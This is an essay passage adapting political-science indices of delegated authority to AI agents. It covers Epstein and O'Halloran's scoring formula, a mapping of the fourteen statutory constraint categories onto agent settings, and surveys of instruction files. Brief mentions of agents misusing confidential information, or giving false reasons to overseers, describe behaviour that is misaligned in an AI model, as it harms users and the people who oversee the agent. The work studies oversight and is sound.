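# Measuring the discretion given to AI agents with political-science indices of delegated authority

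## Delegation, discretion and the documents that give an AI agent its authority

Political scientists use indices of delegated authority to compare how much freedom different laws give the government agencies that carry them out. The two best-known approaches come from the study of American legislation. David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran count the provisions of a law that delegate decisions to an agency, then lower the score for procedural constraints on the agency. John Huber and Charles Shipan treat a longer law as a sign that the legislature has constrained the agency more tightly. AI agents are AI systems with tools that let them act, for example by running code, sending messages or spending money. Prompts, tool lists and permission settings give them their authority, and researchers could in principle code these much as they code statutes.

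As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a score for an AI agent. Whether the score would be meaningful depends on how closely delegating a task to an AI agent resembles delegating one to a government agency.

### The principal-agent problem

A principal is the person or body that hands a task to an agent, who does it on the principal's behalf. For example, a legislature that wants safer drinking water could write a limit for every contaminant into the law, but its members lack the time and the knowledge of chemistry, so they direct an agency to set limits that protect health. Agency staff then decide how much protection is enough and which contaminants to tackle first. In *Where Is Presidential Power?*, Lowande and Shipan (2021) give lack of time and lack of expertise as standard reasons for delegating, and add that vague language spares legislators a controversial decision.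 They cite an estimate that more than 99 per cent of major US laws delegate at least some authority to agencies.

The agency may choose limits that legislators would reject if they knew what it knows, and they may never find out because the agency holds the information. Economists call the resulting losses agency costs, a term that also covers what the principal, here the legislature, spends on setting terms and monitoring the agent.

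Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, borrows a challenge from the technology executive Mustafa Suleyman, in which a user tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. Delegating the task saves the user a great deal of work, but it leaves the agent to decide which platform to use, what transactions to enter, which customers to target and how to market to them. Kolt worries that the agent will deliver profit at the expense of decent business practice, because profit is easier to measure.

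Kolt analyzes this case using the economics of agency and the common law, the judge-made rules that govern, among other things, how lawyers act for clients. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of the American rules, an agent must interpret the principal's words, reasonably infer what the principal wants, and in some circumstances ask the principal for clarification. Sometimes the principal leaves the words vague on purpose, trusting the agent to judge better when the time comes. Kolt concludes that authority is a continuing process of interpretation rather than a fixed mandate. This makes authority hard to measure, since an index scores a text as it stands on one day.

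The analogy with human agents is imperfect. Self-interest is the usual source of trouble with human agents, but Kolt's 2025 preprint of the same article finds only limited, though growing, evidence of it in AI agents. AI agents can still fail their users, for instance by using confidential information in ways nobody asked for. Kolt also doubts that the customary remedies (incentives, monitoring, enforcement) will work well on agents that operate at great speed and scale and whose decisions people cannot interpret. If Kolt is right, control over AI agents has to depend more on limits set in advance, which is one reason to measure those limits.

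*(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) is closer to the statutory indices. It starts from administrative law, which governs what agencies may do and how courts review it. Caputo asks only which decisions about governing AI people might hand to AI systems, but the reasoning applies more broadly. Congress and the courts constrain agencies despite knowing less than the agencies do. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to guide it, and must be very explicit on major questions. Courts that cannot judge the technical merits of a decision can check whether the agency gave its real reasons and considered the whole record.

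Caputo would apply similar rules to AI. A system might work out the thresholds at which a company runs a full risk evaluation, if it had clear guidance and an accountable human could reject its answer. Humans might still write the rules for autonomous weapons, or at least closely direct the system that does. Caputo is hopeful that researchers will be able to inspect an AI system's reasoning better than courts can inspect an agency's. But Kolt treats it as an open scientific question whether AI agents accurately communicate what they "know", and requiring an agent to give reasons does little if those reasons are false.

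Delegation theory also makes predictions that would be worth testing on AI users. Lowande and Shipan report that theories typically expect a legislature to grant more discretion to an executive that shares its aims, and more when the legislature is unsure what the right policy is. The second prediction is uncomfortable when applied to AI, because users would give an agent the most freedom where they are least able to check the result.

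### Discretion and the things it resembles

Lowande and Shipan define discretion as the authority to decide whether to act and, if so, which action to take. An AI agent's discretion is the range of choices its principal leaves it once constraints are applied, including the choice not to act. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a formal theory of AI agents working under a mandate, counts deferral and deliberate non-action among the behaviours an agent may select.

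*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) offers a definition precise enough to write as a set, which it calls a delegation envelope. In simplified notation:

$$D = \{a \in A \mid m(a) = e(a) = p(a) = r(a) = 1\}$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions the agent could take at a given moment, and $D$ is the envelope. An action $a$ belongs to the envelope only if it passes four tests set by the terms the agent works under, each scored 1 for a pass. Roughly, the action must fit the meaning of the request ($m$), rest on adequate evidence ($e$), follow the required procedure ($p$) and fall within what the institution allows ($r$). The agent may act alone inside the envelope, must ask at its edge, and must escalate or abstain outside it.

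The number of actions in this set is an imperfect measure of discretion, because renaming a file and wiring money to a supplier each count as one action. A second, probabilistic version of the envelope partly addresses this problem. Software often has to estimate whether an action passes the four tests, and this version allows the required confidence to rise, but never fall, as the action becomes more severe. An index that counts provisions does not account for severity unless someone adds weights.

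Delegation means handing over a task. A principal can delegate a lot of work while giving an agent hardly any discretion, as when it converts thousands of invoices to a prescribed format and stops at any that do not fit.

Autonomy is how far an agent acts without human involvement, whether or not anyone granted it that freedom. The invoice agent is highly autonomous if it runs all night unattended, even though it decides almost nothing. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* treats autonomy as a design choice, since developers can make an agent work with more or less human involvement without changing its capabilities or surroundings.

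Capability, what the agent is able to do, is the easiest to confuse with authority, and badly configured software does not separate the two. An official with a key to the archive understands that the key is not permission to read every file. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an editor's draft, points out that automated systems have no such understanding. Without access controls and authorisation checks, they act to the limit of what they can do.

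A principal can only delegate legal authority that it has. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) studies agents that operate inside a user's account on someone else's platform, for example to compare products or book travel. The agent's authority derives from the user's, but the platform may refuse automated use of an account that the user could operate by hand. A user's settings can therefore grant an agent wide discretion that it has no secure right to exercise there. Zhang and Xu ask who should control whether agents are allowed, and they favour protecting agents that meet verifiable safety requirements and leaving platforms free to exclude the rest.

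Two cases test these distinctions. The first is a capable agent with narrow instructions. *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* (2026) sketches written limits for an agent that coordinates hospital discharges. The agent may read the patient's chart, compare medication lists and retrieve scheduling information on its own, and it drafts discharge instructions for a clinician. It may not sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient or modify standing medication orders. Suppose a hospital runs this agent on the strongest model on the market and later replaces that model with a stronger one. The agent would become more capable, but its authority would not change, so a score based on the document would rightly stay the same.

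A weak agent can have very wide discretion. For example, an owner might give a small, unreliable model a payment card and the instruction to run a shop as it sees fit, with no approval steps. The model would probably get a few listings wrong and get stuck. A document-based score would be high, which would correctly reflect what the owner handed over but mislead anyone who took it as a measure of how much the agent was deciding. If the owner later switched to a much better model without changing the instructions, the score would stay the same even though the situation would be very different.

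Formal discretion is the discretion recorded in the documents and settings that grant an agent authority. Exercised discretion consists of the choices the agent actually makes without a human deciding them. The shopkeeping agent has plenty of formal discretion but exercises little. The hospital agent may exercise more than it has formally, since a clinician who signs whatever draft appears has left the choice of wording and emphasis to the agent. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes this risk using the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole's distinction between formal and real authority. In their account, real authority belongs to whoever controls information and initiative, regardless of who holds the decision rights on paper. A system that proposes the options can therefore acquire real authority while managers keep the formal sign-off. An agent also has implicit discretion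 over choices that fall to it because its instructions don't cover them or are ambiguous.

### The documents that grant authority

A coder scoring a law can usually begin with a single text, but an AI agent's authority comes from several texts written by different parties. *AI Agents are not ready* observes that an agent's behaviour is steered by the user who prompts it, the provider that trains and hosts it, the platform built around it and the tools it calls. The agent's configuration consists of its standing instructions, tools, permissions and approval settings. A task instruction is a single request to an agent that has already been configured.

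The right-hand column below gives the nearest counterpart in government. These pairings are analogies, and some are loose.

| Document | Usual author | What it settles | Counterpart in government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer rules | The company that trains the model | What the model should refuse to anyone, and whose instructions take priority | A constitution, or a statute that binds every agency |
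| System prompt (standing text that the model receives before any request) | The business that deploys the agent | The agent's job and its general limits | The statute that creates one agency |
| Project instruction file | The team using the agent | House rules for one body of work | A regulation or staff manual |
| Task instruction | The user | One piece of work | An order on a single matter |
| Tool list | The deployer or user | The kinds of action open to the agent | Powers conferred by statute, such as inspecting or fining |
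| Permission settings | An administrator or the user | The data, operations and sums of money within reach | Jurisdiction and budget |
| Approval mode | An administrator or the user | Which actions wait for a human | A duty to obtain consent before acting |

The developer rules are the hardest for a coder to measure because the published text is only part of them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) uses the term "zone of indifference" for the range of requests an AI system carries out without question. Safety training and system instructions set the limits of that zone, but the effects of training are stored in the model's parameters, which contain no text for a coder to read and count.

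Permission settings are almost the reverse case, since they contain few words and software enforces them. The agent in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that reviews computer code may not merge changes into the main program. A prohibition written in the system prompt holds as long as the model follows it, but if an administrator has withheld the merge permission, the prohibition holds whatever the model does, barring a flaw in the software. A researcher working from a list of constraints might well record one constraint in both cases. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) gives a practical reason why so many limits are technical: constraining the resources an agent can reach is more tractable than constraining everything it might do. Some of the grants it describes resemble arrangements in public law. One kind expires at a set time, like a statute with a sunset clause, and another takes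 effect only when several principals approve, like the decision of a board.

Lowande and Shipan describe a measure by Alexander Bolton and Sharece Thrower that is based on an agency's appropriations rather than the statute that created it. The measure divides new budget authority by the number of pages of limitation riders, the clauses that restrict how the agency may use the money. An AI agent with a spending cap and a list of forbidden purchases has a similar grant of authority. Lowande and Shipan object that appropriations alone leave out the authorising statutes, which can widen or narrow discretion by themselves. The same objection applies to AI agents, because a modest spending cap is a poor guide to the discretion of an agent whose system prompt lets it negotiate contracts.

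An approval mode need not require a human to approve every action. *Toward a Science of Intent* notes that institutions already delegate by ratifying rules rather than individual actions, and suggests the same for AI agents. For example, a hospital might approve a rule once that lets its agent rebook any appointment within the same week. A count of approval prompts would miss the discretion this rule gives the agent.

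### Why anyone would want the number

The case for an index is that it could track change across a whole society, since the owner of a single deployment can read its settings. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) are concerned about what they call gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, cultures and states respond to human interests partly through explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, and partly because they need human participation to function. As AI replaces human labour and thought, both kinds of influence can weaken without a machine seizing power or any single handover looking alarming. Competition adds pressure, because an organisation that keeps slow human decision-makers may lose to one that does not. In the conference version, *Position* (2025), they argue that the losses may reinforce one another, with economic power shaping culture and politics, until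 the loss of influence is effectively irreversible.

If the danger is a long run of individually sensible delegations, people would want a running record of how much they have delegated, and Kulveit and colleagues call for estimates of how far disempowerment has gone. A discretion index applied to many agents over many years could supply a modest part of that record. The argument is frightening because the delegation could become irreversible, and the index could show that principals were granting more freedom but not whether they could still take it back.

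*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes accounts of this type for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted while humans are gradually disempowered. It is fair to question this assumption, since the institutions under strain include those that fund the progress. A record of delegated authority would be useful whichever view is right, because it doesn't assume a particular outcome.

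Existing work does not yet provide such a record. Caputo cites Epstein and O'Halloran's book but assigns no scores. *The Delegation Divide* (2026) produces an index by having language models rate how far AI agents could take over occupational tasks. The index measures what people could delegate, and the paper describes it as an upper bound on delegation. The ratings also vary slightly with the prompt. Anthropic's Haiku model put 54.9 per cent of 1,500 tasks at level 2 or above under a neutral prompt, and 56.2 per cent under one that described it as an agent with tools.

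*Template Power* (Startari, 2025), a self-published design for a "Template Authority Index", is the nearest match in vocabulary. Startari proposes to run 1,000 prompts under each of five instruction templates and to code the 5,000 resulting texts, such as device policies, disciplinary decisions and expense memos, on seven indicators. One indicator is a count of vetoes. Another is the delegation ratio, which he defines as the share of sentences that move a decision from an identifiable human role to an impersonal system, an abstract process or the model. The article gives the statistical models and the criteria for success but no results, and it cites neither statutory index.

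Another difference is that Startari codes what models write, whereas Epstein and O'Halloran's method, applied to AI, would code what people write to models. A chatbot with no tools could score high on Startari's ratio by drafting a memo in which "the system" rejects every late expense claim.

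## How Epstein and O'Halloran score the discretion in a law

Supporters of a stricter nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that Congress may not hand its lawmaking power to the executive, believe that legislators dodge blame by leaving hard choices to unelected officials. In *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) agree that delegation without limits would threaten liberty, but they doubt that Congress delegates without limits. They use their index to check this, scoring laws for how much authority they grant and how many conditions they attach.

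Epstein and O'Halloran scored the laws themselves because what Congress does afterwards is hard to interpret. Congress rarely cuts an agency's budget or rewrites its mandate. This could mean that agencies do as they please, as scholars long believed, but Barry Weingast and Mark Moran pointed out that it could also mean Congress has perfect control, because agencies that fear punishment would never need punishing. The text of a law does not have this ambiguity. If Congress had written a limit of one part per million for airborne benzene into the Occupational Safety and Health Act, the secretary of labor would have had little choice but to apply it, and the courts would have overturned anything else.

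### Counting the provisions that delegate

The sample starts with the political scientist David Mayhew's list of 267 important enactments from 1947 to 1990. Mayhew drew on the year-end reviews in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, and on the later judgement of historians and other observers. Epstein and O'Halloran added the important laws of 1991 and 1992. They dropped treaties, constitutional amendments and any law that *Congressional Quarterly*, a publication that covers Congress, had not summarised in enough detail. This left 257 laws.

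Epstein and O'Halloran coded from those summaries, counting the major provisions that *Congressional Quarterly* lists for each law. The average law has 45 major provisions, and the range is from one to 674. This method saves a great deal of reading and lets editors with no stake in the theory decide how to divide each law into provisions. A researcher scoring an AI agent's configuration would normally have no such summary and would have to decide where one provision ends and the next begins.

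The coder checks whether each provision gives the executive branch a decision to make. *Delegating Powers* (Epstein and O'Halloran 1999) describes laws that do and laws that don't. The Clean Air Act of 1970 required industries to use the "best available control technology" and left the Environmental Protection Agency to define "best", a large grant of discretion. In 1973 Congress raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11 per cent, so officials only had to carry out the increase.

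The delegation ratio, $r$, is the share of provisions that delegate:

$$r = \frac{\text{major provisions that delegate to the executive}}{\text{all major provisions}}$$

For example, the summary of the Tax Reform Act of 1969 lists 136 major provisions, of which three delegate substantive authority, so $r$ is about 0.02.

Some provisions are harder to classify. In *Data and Postwar Trends* (online 2009), a chapter of the book, Epstein and O'Halloran concede that the index depends partly on individual judgement. They tried to limit this with written coding rules, which they print in an appendix with a sample coding sheet.

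### Fourteen kinds of constraint

A law can let an agency make a decision and still restrict how the agency makes it. After reviewing research on congressional oversight and the laws in their sample, Epstein and O'Halloran identified fourteen kinds of constraint that any law might contain. For each law, the coder records only whether each kind appears at least once.

| Kind of constraint | What the coder asks | Share of laws containing it |
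|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking requirements | Must the agency make rules or decide cases in a particular way, beyond what the Administrative Procedure Act already demands of agencies? | 79% |
| Reporting requirements | Does the law impose specific reporting duties on the agency's rulemaking? | 55% |
| Time limits | Does any delegated authority expire after a fixed period? | 50% |
| Spending limits | Does the law cap what the agency can allocate to an activity, by a stated sum or a formula? | 50% |
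| Exemptions | Does any group, product or interest escape some part of the regulation for a given period? | 46% |
| Appointment power limits | Does the law restrict executive appointments beyond requiring the Senate's consent? | 32% |
| Consultation requirements | Must the agency consult anyone, public or private, before it takes final action? | 29% |
| Appeals procedures | Does the law set out how a party harmed by the agency's action can appeal? | 26% |
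| Compensations | Does any group, industry or state receive a specific concession, such as extra time to adjust? | 16% |
| Legislative veto | Can Congress, acting alone, veto an agency regulation after the agency has made it? | 13% |
| Legislative action required | Must Congress approve the agency's decisions before they take effect? | 12% |
| Public hearings | Does the law explicitly require public hearings? | 12% |
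| Executive action required | Must the president or another agency approve the agency's decisions before they take effect? | 11% |
| Direct oversight | Does the law set up a review of the agency's activities by an outsider, such as an audit? | 7% |

Each procedure is coded yes or no, so a law with a dozen reporting duties gets the same mark for reporting as a law with one. Exemptions and compensations are presumably on the list of procedures because they settle in advance who gets special treatment, which the agency could otherwise have decided.

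Epstein and O'Halloran describe at length the procedure that Congress created in 1988 for closing military bases. It can illustrate how the questions work, though the coding here is not theirs. A commission of twelve drew up a list of bases to close. The secretary of defense had to consult Congress when choosing the commission's members, and no more than half of its staff could have worked for the Defense Department before, so a coder would probably mark a limit on appointments. The secretary then had fifteen days to accept or reject the whole list, so executive action was required.

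The legislative veto is harder to code, and two careful coders could easily disagree about it. Congress had forty-five working days to pass a resolution rejecting the list, but the president could veto that resolution, and the category covers only a veto that Congress can exercise alone.

The law also let the commission recommend a closure only if the savings would exceed the costs within six years, a limit that no category obviously covers. A congressman from Virginia had asked for this rule to protect Fort Monroe, which stayed open. Clearing the fort of old refuse, including unexploded Confederate shells, would have cancelled out the savings for at least twenty-five years. Most of the fourteen categories concern procedure, but this rule restricted what the commission could decide. If the rule affected the score at all, it would probably count as a provision that doesn't delegate, which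 would lower $r$.

### Combining delegation and constraint

Let $k$ be the number of kinds of constraint that appear in a law. The constraint ratio is $k/14$, and the discretion index, $d$, is

$$d = r\left(1 - \frac{k}{14}\right)$$

Suppose a law has 40 major provisions, 10 of which delegate, and contains 7 of the 14 kinds of constraint. Its delegation ratio is 0.25 and its constraint ratio is 0.5, so its discretion index is 0.125.

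The 1999 article presents the index confusingly. Epstein and O'Halloran write it as $d = r - c$, but their summary table also uses $c$ for a "constraint ratio", which averages 31.03 per cent. The delegation ratio averages 28.42 per cent, so subtracting the constraint ratio from it gives a negative number, yet the table reports average discretion of 18.31 per cent.

The trouble is that $c$ stands for two different quantities. In the formula, it is the constraint ratio already multiplied by the delegation ratio:

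$$c = \frac{k}{14} \times r$$

In the table, the constraint measure is $k/14$ without scaling, as the published figures confirm. The shares in the last column of the table of constraints add up to 4.38 kinds of constraint per law. This is 31.3 per cent of fourteen, which matches the reported average after rounding. The scaled version must average about 10 per cent, the difference between 28.42 and 18.31.

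Epstein and O'Halloran scale the constraints to keep the index from going below zero, to put delegation and constraint into common units, and to get a continuous score between zero and one. Scaling also makes sense because a constraint can only limit power that the law has granted. If a tax law delegates nothing, the agency has no discretion for a reporting requirement to reduce. Each additional kind of constraint lowers the index by one-fourteenth, or about 0.07, in a law where every provision delegates, but by only 0.02 in a law with the average delegation ratio.

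The formula assumes that every kind of constraint removes the same share of the authority granted. An obvious criticism is that a duty to report limits an agency less than a need for Congress's approval does.

### Which laws score high and low

Most of the scores are low. Of the 257 laws, 25 delegate nothing and therefore score zero, and only nine score above 0.5. The scores are low mainly because the laws delegate little, rather than because of constraints. Only 31 laws have a delegation ratio of 0.5 or more even before constraints are counted.

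Some laws score zero because they are simple. The law that made Martin Luther King Jr.'s birthday a public holiday has one major provision and left officials nothing to decide. But some long laws also score zero. The Internal Revenue Code of 1954 has 71 major provisions, the Tax Reduction Act of 1975 has 40 and the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 has 80, and none of these provisions delegates authority. Several laws that increased Social Security benefits or the minimum wage also score zero. Epstein and O'Halloran take this as evidence against the view that Congress delegates to avoid difficult choices, since taxes and benefits are among the most contentious areas of policy.

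A 1961 appropriation for the Inter-American Program and the Selective Service Amendments Act of 1969 both score 1.00, which is possible only when every provision delegates and the law contains none of the fourteen constraints. The Health Research Facilities Amendments of 1965 come next at 0.93, because every provision delegates and the law has one kind of constraint. The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958 scores 0.51, and the Air Quality Act of 1967 scores 0.49. Very short laws can easily reach the extremes, because a law with one provision can only have a delegation ratio of zero or one.

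The averages also give some indirect evidence that Congress adds more constraints when it delegates more. If the delegation ratio and the constraint ratio were uncorrelated, average discretion would be 0.284 × 0.690, or about 0.196. The actual average is 0.183, so laws with a higher delegation ratio tend to contain more kinds of constraint. Part of this correlation may be trivial, since a law that delegates nothing has little reason to constrain anyone.

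### Why a legislature delegates less to an agent it distrusts

Tax laws score lowest, which is reassuring but unsurprising to anyone who follows Congress. Epstein and O'Halloran also ran a harder test, checking whether the index rises and falls as a theory of delegation predicts.

Their theory draws on the economics of the firm. A manufacturer can make a component itself or buy it from a supplier, and legislators can similarly write the details of a policy in committee or leave them to an agency. Legislators want above all to be re-elected, so they choose whichever option hurts them less politically. Writing the details in committee takes time and expertise, and it invites logrolling, in which members trade votes for each other's local projects. Legislators who delegate avoid these problems but give up some control.

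The loss of control comes from what political scientists call bureaucratic drift. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president agree on a policy, but the agency that carries it out wants something different. All three must consent to reverse the agency. The agency can therefore move the policy towards its own preference until any further change would leave at least one of the three worse off, even if none of them originally wanted that outcome. Congress can reduce the drift by requiring the agency to follow certain procedures, or by setting a range in the law, such as letting an agency set farm price supports only between 60 and 90 per cent of a benchmark price.

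Airline safety is an easy case for delegation because it requires technical knowledge, legislators get little credit when planes don't crash, and they and the executive want much the same thing. Legislators can win support by writing a tax break for a particular industry, and they would find it hard to secure the same favours through an agency with an open-ended mandate, so they accept the work of writing tax law themselves.

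The base closings show the effect of distrust. A round of closures after the Vietnam War gave members of Congress the impression that the cuts fell mainly on Democrats. In 1976 Congress required a full environmental impact statement before any closure, which stopped closures for twelve years. By 1988 Congress wanted the savings, but its Democratic majority did not want political appointees at the Defense Department to choose the bases, so a commission chose them instead. The suspicion had some basis, since two years later Dick Cheney, then secretary of defense, proposed a list of closures in which over 99 per cent of the lost jobs were in Democratic districts.

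From this theory Epstein and O'Halloran derive specific forms of the expectations that Lowande and Shipan report: Congress should grant less discretion when the president belongs to the other party, and more on complex subjects. They add a prediction about committees. Congress should grant more discretion when the committee handling a bill is out of step with the rest of the chamber, because members then have less reason to trust the committee with the details. (The wording of this prediction in the article's numbered list contradicts itself, but the argument and the results both run this way.)

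They test these predictions with regressions, which estimate how the index varies with each factor while holding the others constant. Discretion is about 0.04 lower under divided government, when no single party holds the presidency and both chambers. The article calls this a 4 per cent decrease, but that is 4 per cent of the full scale. The average law scores 0.18, so the difference is over a fifth of the average. A finer measure of party conflict gives a similar result. The index falls by nearly 0.02 when the opposition's lead over the president's party in the two chambers widens by ten percentage points.

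The committee prediction also holds. Epstein and O'Halloran compared the voting records of each committee's majority-party members with those of their party as a whole, and found more discretion in laws from committees whose members' records differed more from the party's. The Agriculture Committee represents farm interests much more heavily than Congress as a whole does, and its laws delegate a considerable amount, although one might expect it to guard its power to hand out benefits.

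The evidence on complexity is less direct, because nobody has a good measure of how complex a subject is. Epstein and O'Halloran assume that committees dealing with more complicated matters hold more hearings. An extra 24 hearings, one standard deviation, goes with an increase of roughly 0.02 in the discretion index. But committees might also hold hearings because a subject is getting political attention, so Epstein and O'Halloran tried a second measure, the breadth of a committee's jurisdiction, which they measured without counting hearings. Breadth correlates with the number of hearings at 0.63 and also predicts more discretion.

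These results are evidence for the index because a bad measure would probably not have produced them. If the scores were noise, we would not expect them to fall when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress. The coders scored provisions and procedures, and party control is not part of the formula. The theory also has support apart from the index, so the reasoning is not circular. It is plausible that people give less freedom to agents they distrust, and the base closings illustrate this without any scores.

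The support for the index is still fairly weak. The delegation ratio alone might have passed the same test, so the results are stronger evidence that the index ranks laws roughly correctly than that adjusting for fourteen equally weighted constraints is right. Different kinds of law may also pass under divided government. The regressions use 292 observations rather than 257 because they include laws that went to more than one committee, and Epstein and O'Halloran left out some outliers that strongly influenced the estimates.

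An index for AI agents would need a similar test, because a plausible list of categories does not show that the scores measure discretion. One test would be whether scores fall when a company gives the same job to a model it trusts less. If they did not fall, it would be hard to tell whether the index was poor or the company had copied its old settings without thinking about them.

### The European version

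The political scientist Fabio Franchino adapted the index to European Union law, using twelve categories of constraint instead of fourteen. He could not have used the American definitions unchanged, because they refer to the Senate's consent to appointments, the Administrative Procedure Act and audits by the General Accounting Office, none of which exist in the European Union. But the method does not depend on American institutions, since a coder can still identify which provisions delegate authority and which kinds of constraint are present.

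Changing the list of constraints changes the scale. With twelve categories, each kind of constraint removes a twelfth of the delegated authority instead of a fourteenth. Had Epstein and O'Halloran added another fourteen categories that never occurred in their sample, every constraint ratio would have halved and average discretion would have risen from 0.18 to 0.23, with no change in the laws. A researcher who drew up a list for AI agents could compare agents coded with that list, but could not say that an agent scoring 0.4 had more discretion than an American agency scoring 0.2.

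## Coding the constraints on an AI agent by category

Coding the constraints on AI agents, like coding those in European laws, requires a rewritten list, but most of the fourteen American categories have a recognisable counterpart. The sample lines in this table are invented, and another researcher could reasonably choose different pairings.

| Category of constraint on a government agency | Nearest constraint on an AI agent | Sample line of configuration |
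|---|---|---|
| Spending limits | A cap on money, on calls to a tool, or on tokens (the units of text that a model processes) | "Spend at most $500 a month on advertising." |
| Time limits | Access that expires | "Your access to the payroll system ends on 31 March." |
| Legislative action required | The principal approves an action before it takes effect | "Show me every email before you send it." |
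| Executive action required | Another agent or an automated check approves first | "Publish the page only if the security scan passes." |
| Legislative veto | A period in which the principal can cancel | "Hold each order for an hour so that I can cancel it." |
| Reporting requirements | Logs and summaries | "Record every file you change, with the reason." |
| Consultation requirements | A duty to ask for someone's view before acting | "Ask the design team for comments before you change the home page." |
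| Rulemaking requirements | A set procedure for reaching a decision | "Reproduce the fault before you try to fix it." |
| Exemptions | Files, accounts or people that the agent must leave alone | "Do not open anything in the legal folder." |
| Appointment power limits | Limits on which models or helper agents may do the work | "Use only models on the approved list." |
| Appeals procedures | A route to a human for anyone the agent's decision harms | "Tell rejected applicants how to ask for a human review." |
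| Direct oversight | Review by an outsider | "An outside auditor checks 50 of your decisions each quarter." |
| Public hearings | No close match | |
| Compensations | No close match | |

The two approval categories differ in who approves. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) gives the example of a developer who tells a coding agent to "commit and push only when asked", so the agent may not save its changes to the shared project until the principal says so. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a setting in which a second model checks the coding agent's riskier actions in the user's place, which is closer to a law that makes one agency wait for another. If the checking model refuses three actions in a row or twenty in one session, the software falls back on the first kind of approval and asks the user.

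A coder could easily confuse consultation with approval. A rule requires approval if the design team's objection would stop the change, whatever word the principal used. If the agent has to ask but may ignore the answer, the rule requires only consultation.

Exemptions are a less exact match. The exemptions that Epstein and O'Halloran count last for a set period, whereas a folder that an agent may not open is usually off limits permanently. But both rules exclude something from what the decision-maker may act on.

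The appointments category can apply to AI agents, even though the Senate does not confirm them, because a principal can restrict who exercises the authority. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a format for signed grants of authority to AI agents that includes the agent's cryptographic key and model version. This would give a principal a way to stop someone from quietly substituting a different model.

A stop button doesn't count as a veto here because it prevents the agent's next action but doesn't undo the last one. It is more like Congress's power to repeal a law, which has no category of its own because it applies to every law.

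Public hearings let people speak before an agency decides, but the owner of an agent that books travel has no duty to hold them. A city council might hold hearings before letting an agent handle parking appeals, but those would constrain the council's decision to use an agent, not the agent's decisions. The compensations category doesn't fit AI agents for a similar reason. A law may give an industry two extra years to adjust because regulation will be costly for it. A shop might tell its agent to send vouchers to customers whose parcels are late, but the vouchers are part of the agent's job, not compensation for the burden of giving it authority.

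If a researcher keeps both categories anyway, no agent can have more than twelve of the fourteen kinds of constraint, so even the most constrained agent would keep a seventh of its delegation ratio.

### Constraints that the statutory list leaves out

Some important limits on AI agents don't fit any of the fourteen categories. One is the sandbox, a closed computing environment that keeps an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. The categories were drawn from statutes, and Congress has no way to make an agency regulate an isolated copy of the economy. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) includes a settings file for Claude Code that turns on a sandbox and blocks all web access, presumably so that the agent can't look up the published results it is meant to reproduce.

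Another constraint is a limit on irreversible actions. In auto mode, Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project without a check, because people can review the edits in the project's version history. The default rules block actions such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or overwriting the shared history. A veto period gives the principal time to cancel a particular action, whereas a reversibility rule limits the agent to actions that someone could still undo later.

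Agents can also create other agents, and a principal may want to limit how many they create or how long the chain of delegation gets. *AESP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that spend money, sets a configurable limit of five layers and charges each sub-agent's spending to its parent's budget. A parent agent can't approve its own sub-agent's requests, which go to the human instead. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a budget of six ceilings, including limits on the depth of delegation, the number of irreversible effects and the cost of computing. These ceilings can only fall as authority passes down the chain. Government agencies also pass work to subordinates and contractors, but the statutory list has no category for it.

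### Which constraints people use

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on commercial products. It records 45 items of information on each of 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025, based on public documents and correspondence with developers, not on tests of the agents. Despite its name, the Index is a catalogue and does not calculate a discretion score.

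Twenty of the 30 agents have a documented way for the user to pause or stop them. Ten show a detailed trace of their actions, which would count as reporting, and nine have a documented sandbox or similar isolation. Three command-line agents ask for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files, while four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Staufer and colleagues found third-party testing for only three agents, and this is a weak match for direct oversight because testing a product is different from auditing the decisions it makes for a particular principal.

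These figures measure public documentation, which may not show every constraint on an agent. Of the 240 safety-related entries in the Index, 135 have no public information. Staufer and colleagues distinguish "none found" from a confirmed "none". Treating both as zero would lower the constraint ratio of every poorly documented agent, making the most secretive developers appear to grant the most discretion. The coding sheet therefore needs an "unknown" option alongside "yes" and "no".

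Instruction files show more closely what principals write for themselves. Many software projects keep a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md that coding agents read before they start work. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, checked 22,854 popular, active projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code, and found such a file in 26 per cent of them. Zarzycki used Claude models to code the contents. In a weighted sample of 992 projects, 98 per cent had at least one rule and 78 per cent prohibited something. About half had a rule on checking the work before declaring it finished, which was the most common subject. The nearest statutory category is rulemaking requirements, which was also the most common constraint in American laws.

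The topic figures are rough. A human reviewer read 60 statements without seeing the models' answers and chose the same broad subject area as the models only 43 to 50 per cent of the time.

Many of the rules in these files fit none of the fourteen kinds. Around three-quarters of Zarzycki's projects have rules on code conventions. *Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (2026) quotes a rule file that tells the agent to "avoid classes", which are a way of organising code. The developer has made a decision that the agent could have made, as Congress did when it raised benefits by exactly 11 per cent. Rules like this lower the delegation ratio but do not change the constraint ratio.

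Security rules look more like statutory constraints, but fewer files contain them. *Agent READMEs* (2025) sorted the contents of instruction files into sixteen categories and concluded that developers write them mainly to help agents run and maintain code. By Yan's account, that study found security content in 14.8 per cent of files. Yan then looked at security rules in particular, using a language model to pick them out of 481 CLAUDE.md files. It marked 870 passages, spread over 201 projects:

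| Subject of the rule | Passages | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|
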